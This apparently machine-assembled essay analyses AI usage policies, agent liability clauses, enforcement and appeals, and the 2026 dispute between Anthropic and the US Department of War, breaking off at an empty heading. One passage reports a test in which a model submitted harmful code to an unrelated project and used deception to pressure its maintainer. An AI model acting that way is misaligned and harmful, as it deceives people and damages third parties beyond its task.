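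Google has reused one clause across several products. In November 2025 the *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* made the customer "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access to data and systems, supervising them, and all their actions. The *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* contain a clause with the same title and opening sentence, but the customer must also decide whether an agent suits the purpose. The definition of "AI Agents" in the terms for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, also makes the user solely responsible for agents' actions, access and fitness for the job.

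The new rules on agents are already becoming boilerplate. Google's clause is much the same for a programmer, who can usually undo a bad change to a file, as for a company, which can't take back what an agent has told a customer. In both cases, the word "solely" leaves Google with no share of the responsibility.

The number of tasks also affects the duty to supervise. Intelligibberish's *Chrome's Auto Browse Lets Google's AI Surf the Web for You* (2026), a blog post critical of the feature's privacy, reports that Google launched auto browse in Chrome on 28 January 2026. The most expensive plan allows 200 multi-step tasks a day. A customer who used them all over a 16-hour day would start one about every five minutes and be responsible for each.

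### Controls for machines

Anthropic's rules on physical machines depart furthest from the chatbot model. For advice and decisions, a qualified person has to review what Claude recommends before it takes effect. Advance review can't work for a robot that makes many small movements a minute, so in the November 2026 policy Anthropic replaced it with the ability to intervene. Cornelißen lists the rule on physical machines as new, while the rule on advice and decisions had an earlier version.

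The controls apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do one of six things:

- move through space that people share
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on a person's body
- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shut-offs
- run industrial processes where a fault could hurt workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits such as those on speed, force, temperature and dose.

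The last requirement is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on Claude's behaviour or anyone's attention. If a warehouse robot's motor controller caps its speed at walking pace, a mistaken command from the model can't make the robot move faster. Baracaldo recommends this kind of mechanism for concrete rules. The list now includes warehouse robots, which earlier sections used as an example of an unlisted use.

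Some of the wording still leaves decisions to the deployer. A forklift that loses its connection can stop, but a drone that stops will fall, and a pump that stops may deprive a patient of a drug. Anthropic therefore allows the equipment to hold a "safe state", which the deployer has to work out. The policy also doesn't limit how many machines one person may watch. A company could assign one qualified person to forty robots and claim to comply, even though that person couldn't watch them all at once.

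The controls are meant to prevent injury, so they do little to keep the robot in the tenant's corridor from frightening her. It moves slowly, a guard can switch it off, and it stops when it loses its connection, so it meets every physical requirement.

Anthropic's section on machines excludes household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience. It also excludes commands that a qualified person reviews before the machine carries them out, equipment that only monitors, and laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. OpenAI's usage policies have no comparable section. The closest entries are critical infrastructure and product safety components, both on its list of areas where high-stakes actions need human review.

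None of this covers a robot that runs a downloaded model. Zhang and colleagues note that a cloud provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over when someone runs the weights on their own machine. The rule about losing the connection would not apply either, because there is no connection to lose. The licence may still forbid harmful uses, if someone has kept it with the model.

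### When the model chooses the harmful step

The rules so far assume that a person wants something and the agent goes about it badly or too forcefully. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw a case that did not fit this assumption. Its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project unrelated to the test, submitting harmful code and using deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it does not show how the model behaves in an ordinary product.

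Anthropic's policy prohibits both the code and the deception. The difficulty is deciding whose conduct this was. The programmer is the user who deployed the agent, so she has to answer for the attack. The exception for security testing wouldn't help her, because it requires the system owner's permission or a programme that invites such testing, and the volunteer offered neither.

One can reasonably argue that the user is still responsible, because the user decides whether the agent can reach the internet, which accounts it can use and how closely anyone watches it. If "the model chose to do it" were a defence, people who intended the harm could use it too, and a developer could rarely prove their intent.

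The argument is weak because the user can't change what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI's terms require users to give agents "clear instructions", and Google's require users to supervise them. Clear instructions don't always work, as Baracaldo's example of the deleted database showed. Cutting off internet access would protect the volunteer, but it isn't an option for an agent that has to use the web.

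Only the developer can retrain a model that customers use through its service, yet Anthropic's standard terms leave the customer to bear the consequences when the model does something nobody asked for. The consumer terms warn that actions may not "operate as you intended", which treats such an action as a defect the customer has accepted, while the Usage Policy treats it as the customer's breach. Neither document gives Anthropic a duty to the programmer or the volunteer in these cases.

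### Agents on other companies' websites

An agent that uses a browser is also subject to other companies' boilerplate. Many websites' terms ban automated access, a rule meant to stop bots that copy whole sites or flood them with traffic. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, forbid reaching the service "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. If another company's agent logged in to Claude to ask one question for its owner, it would break this rule.

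Read literally, a ban on automated access covers both a person who sends an agent to buy one pair of shoes and the operator of a bot that makes a million requests, because it depends on the means of access, not the amount. The drafters didn't have the shopper in mind, but the website's owner may have good reasons to exclude the shopper's agent too. Agents don't look at advertisements, and they may make mistakes that the shop has to fix.

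Anthropic's policy also forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", and users answer for their agents' actions. A user whose agent breaches a shop's standard terms may therefore also breach the contract with Anthropic, which never saw the shop's terms and has no control over how often they change. Much depends on the meaning of "circumvent", which Anthropic is the first to interpret. An agent that defeats a test meant to keep out bots has clearly circumvented something, but one that merely opens a page whose terms ban bots may not have.

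In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop from a customer's own Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent needed Amazon's permission and should identify itself instead of passing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent already had the customer's permission and needed no other. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Both rulings dealt only with what Perplexity could do while the case continued.

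If the judge's reasoning prevails, a shopper could follow the AI developer's terms exactly and still need the shop's consent to use an agent. The shop could enforce a clause it probably wrote with bots in mind, and admit its own agents or those of paying partners while keeping others out. If Perplexity's argument prevails, a website could no longer rely on its standard terms to treat a customer's agent differently from the customer, and would have to use technical barriers or write a narrower rule about volume.

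Google has also had to clarify its terms for agents. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that Google suspended a developer's account in a dispute over Antigravity. The incident drew the attention of Elon Musk and Epic Games head Tim Sweeney, and several developers questioned whether to use Gemini with their main Google accounts. After a weekend of complaints, Google revised the terms. Developers may now use Antigravity through supported third-party tools and coding agents, which the earlier terms had left unclear. Anyone who breaks the rules will lose access to Antigravity but keep the rest of their Google account, including Gmail.

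## How a use the text does not mention is judged and enforced

The provider is the first to judge whether a doubtful use is allowed, using software and sometimes staff, and its decision takes effect immediately. Few of these uses reach a court. Google, for example, revised its Antigravity terms without waiting for a court to interpret the old ones.

Suppose an engineering firm suspects that an employee leaked a tender price to a competitor. The firm has eighteen months of door-badge records and archived office chats, collected for other reasons. A security manager uploads them to Claude and asks where one engineer went and whom she talked to in the weeks before the leak. The engineer doesn't know about the search. Anthropic bans "tracking" people without their consent, but nobody is following her, and the firm already holds the data.

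### From a flag to a closed account

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways the company learns of misuse: its own detection systems and reports from users. The engineer can't report a search she has never heard of, so detection depends on Anthropic's systems. A filter would receive a list of door entries, some messages and a question about one person. Its input would be the same if every employee had agreed to such searches, because the consent forms would be stored separately in the firm's files.

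If the software flags the request, Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. The change matters most when it is unclear whether a rule covers a use. Anthropic can now act if it thinks the firm's search of old records might count as tracking, without first deciding that it does.

Anthropic has also added warnings to its list of possible responses, which already included slowing down, suspending and terminating an account. A warning suits an unclear clause because the customer learns how the provider reads the text before losing access. But Anthropic doesn't have to warn first. In April 2026, an anonymous forum user, alpinisme, wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had woken up to find their Claude accounts suspended. The writer couldn't work out why, and at least a day later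 the company was still waiting for an answer to its appeal. This is one side of one dispute, and Anthropic may have had a good reason. A suspension like this would still stop all of the engineering firm's work on Claude, not just the leak investigation.

### Appeals and what providers disclose

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The table adds the appeals, including those for the second half of 2025.

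| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The jump in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more carefully, or both. In the first half of 2026, only about 3 people appealed for every 100 who lost accounts. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong at the same 11% rate, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

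These figures also include bans unrelated to the Usage Policy, such as those for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by rule. So nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 42,000 successful appeals were about an unclear clause rather than, say, a mistaken location check.

Most developers disclose less about enforcement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular study led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies on what they make public. Klyman reports that all ten developers in the first edition, published in 2023, disclosed which uses they allowed and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users a reason when enforcing it.

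*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, scores 13 companies. It awards one point for disclosing each of five parts of a usage policy: who may use the model, which uses the company allows, how it enforces the rules, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. All 13 companies earned the points for users and uses. Of the remaining three points, Meta earned none, six companies earned one, five earned two, and Anthropic earned all three. Together they earned 19 of the 39 points for enforcement and regional differences. At least seven companies must therefore have left out how they enforce their policy, how often they do so, or both.

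The average usage-policy score of 69% is well above the overall average of about 41%. Companies are fairly open about what they forbid but much less open about how they enforce those rules. The 2023 and 2025 results aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced the questions about justification and appeals with ones about enforcement frequency and regional differences. The index therefore no longer measures whether a suspended customer learns the reason, which is what the engineering firm would most want to know. Wan and colleagues also found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so readers can't calculate a ban rate from the number of bans.

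Enforcement can also deter useful work, because a researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers may look just like someone who wants those answers. Klyman cites Longpre and others, who found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

### Does "tracking" include old records?

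If the firm challenged its suspension, the argument would depend on the meaning of "track." In June 2024 Anthropic forbade customers to "target or track" a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. Tracking someone usually means following them in real time, but a detective can also track a suspect's movements through last year's phone records, so the word is unclear.

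Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*. The reasoning is that the drafter could have been clearer and the customer had no say. The rule favours the firm, as the customer. But courts usually apply it only if the term is still ambiguous after they have considered everything else, and they are less willing to use it where two large companies negotiated the text.

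Before that point, a court may interpret the word in light of the words around it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence, partly because the neighbouring words were "record" and "document". Courts read contracts this way too. Here the neighbouring words favour Anthropic, because the 2024 clause gave facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples, and the first and last commonly rely on stored data. Police departments predict crime from past reports, and facial recognition programs compare a face with existing photographs.

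An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed the tracking ban under deceptive content, after the bans on impersonating a human and running disinformation campaigns. A reader might have concluded that the ban was about tricking people, which a firm reading its own door records doesn't do. Moving the clause to a section on surveillance made it easier to read the ban broadly, even though much of the wording stayed the same.

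A court may also ask what a customer would reasonably have expected. The doctrine of reasonable expectations developed mainly in insurance, where buyers rarely read the small print. In a 1975 Iowa case, a company's burglary policy paid out only if the burglar left visible marks on the building's exterior. The burglar left marks only on an inside door, and the court ruled for the policyholder because no ordinary buyer would have expected that condition. The engineering firm could argue that nobody expects to lose a software account over an internal investigation. Anthropic could answer that most people would consider it surveillance to secretly reconstruct an employee's contacts. Many American courts apply the doctrine only to insurance, so the firm could not count on it.

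A court could reasonably have decided either way under the 2024 wording. It might also have considered the firm's behaviour, as the New York judge did in the pari passu litigation, and the secrecy of the search would not have helped the firm.

Anthropic answers the question in its November 2026 text, where the ban now covers monitoring a person's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen reads this as treating someone who tracks a person through old logs and chats the same as someone who watches live. The firm's search now falls under the ban unless the engineer consented. Another new clause forbids improving tools for such surveillance, so a software company that used Claude to write the search program could also be in breach.

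The new wording raises other questions. Looking up whether the engineer entered the building on one day uses old data, but one lookup is hard to call monitoring. It is also unclear whether she consented by signing an employment contract that mentioned security checks. A help page on agents, which Anthropic still had online in December 2025, forbade monitoring people "without notification or consent". This suggests that telling the staff would have been enough, but the policy itself now requires consent.

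Consent may be harder to obtain than Anthropic's drafters expected, because regulators often doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. European data protection law allows some processing without consent, and Cornelißen advises companies that analyse individual employees' messages to have either consent or another legal basis. Anthropic's policy has no exception for other legal bases, so a European employer could lawfully investigate a suspected leak and still break Anthropic's rule. Even with valid consent, the policy's rules on human review and disclosure would apply to any recommendation to discipline the engineer.

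For a search made before November 2026, the doctrines of interpretation may help the firm less than they seem to. A judge might agree with the firm about the meaning of "track" but still find Anthropic's mistaken reading reasonable, and Anthropic's commercial terms require only a reasonable reading for a suspension. An unclear clause has more reasonable readings than a clear one, so vagueness that counts against Anthropic when a judge interprets the clause can also help it justify the suspension.

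A software vendor that copies Anthropic's tracking ban into its own customer terms becomes the party that offered the wording, so a court would probably resolve doubts about its meaning against the vendor. The vendor could then have to provide a customer with a service that gets the vendor's own Claude account suspended.

### Who has agreed to the terms

American courts generally find that someone has agreed to online terms if the person had reasonable notice of them and then did something that showed agreement. Clicking "I agree" next to a link to the terms is usually enough, even if the person never opens the link. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could find only by scrolling below the download button, because clicking the button didn't show that they had agreed to the terms.

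Under Anthropic's consumer terms, anyone who accesses its services counts as having agreed to the terms, and the usage policy is part of the contract. That clause would carry little weight against someone who had never seen it, but a visible link on the sign-up page normally solves the problem. The engineering firm has an account, so it would struggle to deny that it agreed. The engineer, whom the tracking ban protects, has not agreed to the terms and ordinarily can't sue under a contract between two other parties, so she would have to rely on privacy or employment law.

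Now suppose the firm runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The model's original licence bans surveillance, but the firm got a modified copy from somebody who had labelled it "MIT". Licence terms are commonly lost this way. The firm never clicked on the original terms and had no notice of them. The person who relabelled the model may have broken a promise to pass the restrictions on. If so, the developer has a claim against that person, who may be anonymous and have no money. The developer has no obvious contract claim against the firm.

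Copyright could fill the gap because it applies even to people who never agreed to the developer's terms. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of his open-source licence. If copyright protects model weights, the firm needs permission to copy them even though it agreed to nothing. If it doesn't, the firm may have no duties to the developer.

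### Whether a court would enforce them

Some legal scholars think copyright usually protects neither the weights nor the outputs of AI models. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the weights during training, and the model produces the outputs. A licence permits what would otherwise infringe a right, so where no right exists, the developer may have nothing to license.

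The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Recent rulings have tended to make this a bigger obstacle. It is most serious for terms that restrict competition, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude's outputs to train another AI model without permission, because that ban resembles a right to control copies of text that nobody owns. A promise to have a person review loan refusals has little to do with copying, so it should be easier to enforce.

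Other laws offer limited help. The US ban on breaking digital locks protects copyrighted works, so it may not apply if the work behind the lock has no copyright. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the main federal hacking law doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access. The engineering firm's manager had a valid account and used it for a purpose Anthropic forbids, which looks more like misuse than hacking.

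The scholars who make this argument think weak terms have benefits, because broad restrictions discourage good-faith research, limit competition, and can give companies something close to copyright that no legislature granted. They accept that developers would lose some tools against misuse. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those by statute.

As of late 2024, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its AI terms. That December, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. The case rested mainly on hacking and racketeering statutes, and the use of stolen credentials raised no hard question about what a usage policy means. No reported judgment since then appears to have settled the meaning of a disputed clause in an AI usage policy. Amazon's case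 against Perplexity concerned access to Amazon's shopping website, not the meaning of such a clause.

Despite the lack of lawsuits, the terms for a model behind an API affect behaviour, even if a court would refuse to enforce them. The provider can enforce its reading by closing the account, and the customer must then decide whether to sue under a contract that excludes liability for losses from the suspension. The engineering firm would probably buy access to another model instead.

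Suspending a customer also costs the provider revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering that customers whose use violated company rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A provider may therefore be tempted to read a doubtful clause generously when the customer spends a lot, and nobody outside would know. Other customers also learn nothing from a private decision. Every employer would have learned the limit on "tracking" from a court ruling, but at most the suspended firm learns it from a suspension, and perhaps not even that firm if the provider gives no reason.

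If a firm runs downloaded weights, the developer has no account to close, so it would have to persuade a court that the licence binds the firm. A statute against secretly tracking employees would apply to the firm regardless of the model it used or the label that came with the download.

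## The clash between Anthropic's usage policy and the US military's standard terms

Most customers who dislike a usage policy can only complain or buy another model, but the US military had a standard clause that contradicted Anthropic's usage policy and could punish suppliers that refused it. In February 2026 neither side would give up its wording. Two courts have since reached opposite results on the punishment, and neither has said which uses the two texts would allow.

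### How the two texts met

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, began using dedicated "Claude Gov" models through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling at about the same time.

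Anthropic had already tailored its policy for the Department. By January 2026 the version that the Department's platform suppliers accepted allowed offensive hacking, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still excluded "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions, because it couldn't see the Department's prompts and couldn't alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

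The tailoring was useful in practice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, so Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand boilerplate with an AI strategy memorandum that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. The same wording would then cover both a tool that summarises emails and one that helps choose targets.

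The Department had considered AI contracts in more detail a few months earlier, in its August 2025 guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the guide and argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in its strategy.

### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel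 companies to supply what it needs.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. He had already offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that the order to contractors had no basis in statute. The formal notice of the designation arrived on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

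Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He objected to terms that limited the Department beyond what the law requires, to Anthropic's statements in the press, and to what he called its demand for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the phrase referred to a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to an exclusion. Under the theory of incomplete contracts, some procedure of this kind would make sense for cases the text can't settle. But an intercontinental missile can arrive in about half an hour, and a commander would not want to use any of that time calling a supplier for an exception.

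Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop it. A developer that can't see how its model is being used has few ways to check compliance with its contract except to ask, but Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software.

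### What "lawful" leaves open

The "any lawful use" clause gives the Department residual control, meaning it gets every use that no law forbids. Because every use is either lawful or unlawful, the clause seems to solve the problem of unlisted deployments, but it also inherits every gap and ambiguity in the law.

Suppose an analyst buys a year of phone location data covering 50,000 residents near a naval base. Checking one person's movements by hand takes an hour, so checking everyone would take one analyst about 25 years of full-time work, and nobody would do it. An AI system could finish in an afternoon, and the law may treat the manual and AI searches alike.

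The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches, but it is unclear whether buying data, or analysing data an agency already holds, counts as a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered location data it buys from brokers. Executive orders and the Department's own rules add limits, such as requiring an authorised purpose, but protecting a naval base might well qualify as an authorised purpose.

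In the negotiations, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not address. Until now, the cost of the labour that surveillance requires has helped protect privacy, and no clause about lawfulness replaces that protection.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits them if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. An officer who sends out armed drones with a patrol area, a type of target and a six-hour limit may have exercised appropriate judgment even though the drones select the individual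 targets. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

The Department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. An "any lawful use" clause would then allow more, with no amendment to the contract. The "mandatory law" versions of the pari passu clause gave governments a similar advantage. Congress and the courts still constrain the Department, and a statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind it whatever its contracts allowed.

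### What the exclusions leave open

Anthropic's exclusions name the uses that worried it, but neither is worded precisely. The check on residents near the naval base is plainly "mass" if it covers all 50,000. It is less clear whether the word fits if software first narrows the list to 500 people and an analyst reads only those files. "Surveillance" might not include a single analysis of old data, and the same doubt arose over "tracking" in the engineering firm example. Foreign intelligence, which Anthropic allows, also picks up messages between foreigners and Americans.

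The weapons exclusion appears in two versions. The court documents refer to "lethal autonomous warfare", while Anthropic's public statement referred to fully autonomous weapons, which it described as taking people out of the loop entirely. If Claude identifies targets and an officer approves one every 20 seconds, the public version seems to allow it because a person is still in the loop, though the officer may be doing little more than clicking. If Claude directs unarmed drones that find targets for artillery and nobody checks the targets, no single weapon is fully autonomous, but "lethal autonomous warfare" probably covers the whole arrangement.

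The two sides could have written better definitions, and they exchanged draft language for three months. The Department told reporters that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic and the Department disagreed less about any planned operation than about who would decide doubtful cases.

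### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic and soon published part of the text. The agreement accepted "all lawful purposes" and added several limits. After criticism, OpenAI announced further wording in early March. xAI had reportedly accepted the Department's standard for classified systems in February, and in April the news site The Information described terms Google had agreed to.

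| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| The Department's standard clause | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | None |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Not where law or Department policy requires human control | Its own filters, delivery through the cloud and security-cleared staff |
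| Google, as reported | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for them without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's surveillance rule is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. It would probably cover the purchased location data in the naval base example. But it bans only intentional surveillance and is tied to existing law, so the Department could argue that it doesn't cover a search for foreign agents that happened to include the residents.

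OpenAI gave up more on weapons. Its limit applies only where law or policy already requires human control, so it depends on Directive 3000.09. The contract cites the January 2023 version, and OpenAI argued that a later, looser version would not loosen the contract. Google's reported wording asks for "appropriate" oversight, which is vague in the same way as the directive. It also states what the system is "intended" for, which is weaker than a prohibition.

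OpenAI relies more on technical enforcement. It kept control of the filters around its model, whereas Anthropic had handed over a model it could no longer control. OpenAI said this gave its agreement more safeguards than earlier agreements for classified AI. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Nobody outside the companies and the Department can test either claim, because the filters and most of the contract are secret.

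The comparison with OpenAI weakens the Department's position somewhat. If a supplier's limits on lawful uses were an unacceptable danger in themselves, OpenAI's limits should also have troubled the Department. The Department could answer that OpenAI's limits mostly repeat the law and leave the Department to interpret it. That difference is real for weapons but smaller for surveillance.

### Who should draw the line

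The Department's best argument concerns democratic control. Voters elect the president, and Congress writes the laws and funds the armed forces, but Amodei was not elected. A military that buys from dozens of suppliers could not plan an operation if each had its own list of forbidden missions. Contract exclusions matter even without an off switch, because a careful contractor may hold back in a doubtful case for fear of a breach. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful uses after it has taken the contract.

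Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its model's limits. Amodei told the Department that his proposals came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer that knows a rope will break at a certain load would be expected to say so, whatever the buyer's rank. Anthropic isn't the only one with knowledge of the model, since the Department tests each model before use with prompts that imitate its real work. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought to include, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon may kill people before anyone corrects it.

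At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges took this as a reason for the Department to distrust Anthropic, but it also supports Anthropic's side, since it is at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

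The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance. Claude could probably analyse the location data well, though Amodei warned that it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The main objection is that nobody should do this analysis. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, and in a democracy Congress should decide it. But until Congress acts, a company may refuse to sell a service it thinks harmful, as long as the government can buy it elsewhere.

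How easily the Department can replace the supplier therefore partly determines which argument is stronger. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from. If that is true, Anthropic's refusal meant only that the Department had to change software, and the exclusions gave no one a veto over military policy. The democratic argument would be much stronger if one company had the only adequate model, or if every supplier insisted on the same exclusions.

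### Two rulings on the punishment

The Department had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One went to Lin's court in California and the other to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review exclusions under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending.

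On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The older statute, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and now relied on the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". Any supplier could in theory poison a future version, and the Department decides when to install one.

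Boilerplate contributed to the government's defeat. The 2010 law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's documents repeated the statutory phrase without discussing any alternative, and his six notices to congressional committees were identical. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these as "boilerplate statements" and inferred that he had never made the required determination.

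On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department. The definition in the 2018 law includes the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas wrote for the majority that this required no bad motive, and Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no off switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

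The two definitions differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts do conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and cited Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's about the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin's view better explains why the measures were so broad, since the government could have dropped Anthropic as a supplier without telling other companies to stop trading with it. The D.C. Circuit's view fits the timing better, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost its contracts only after it refused the clause.

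The September ruling could affect any developer that sells to the government. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant "manipulate" to cover deceptive sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. Under the majority's reading, both a usage restriction and the training that makes a model refuse could count as evidence of a security risk, even if the supplier had disclosed them from the start.

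The designations are narrower in practice than Hegseth first announced. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. Before Lin's injunction, however, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures.

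### What the courts did not decide

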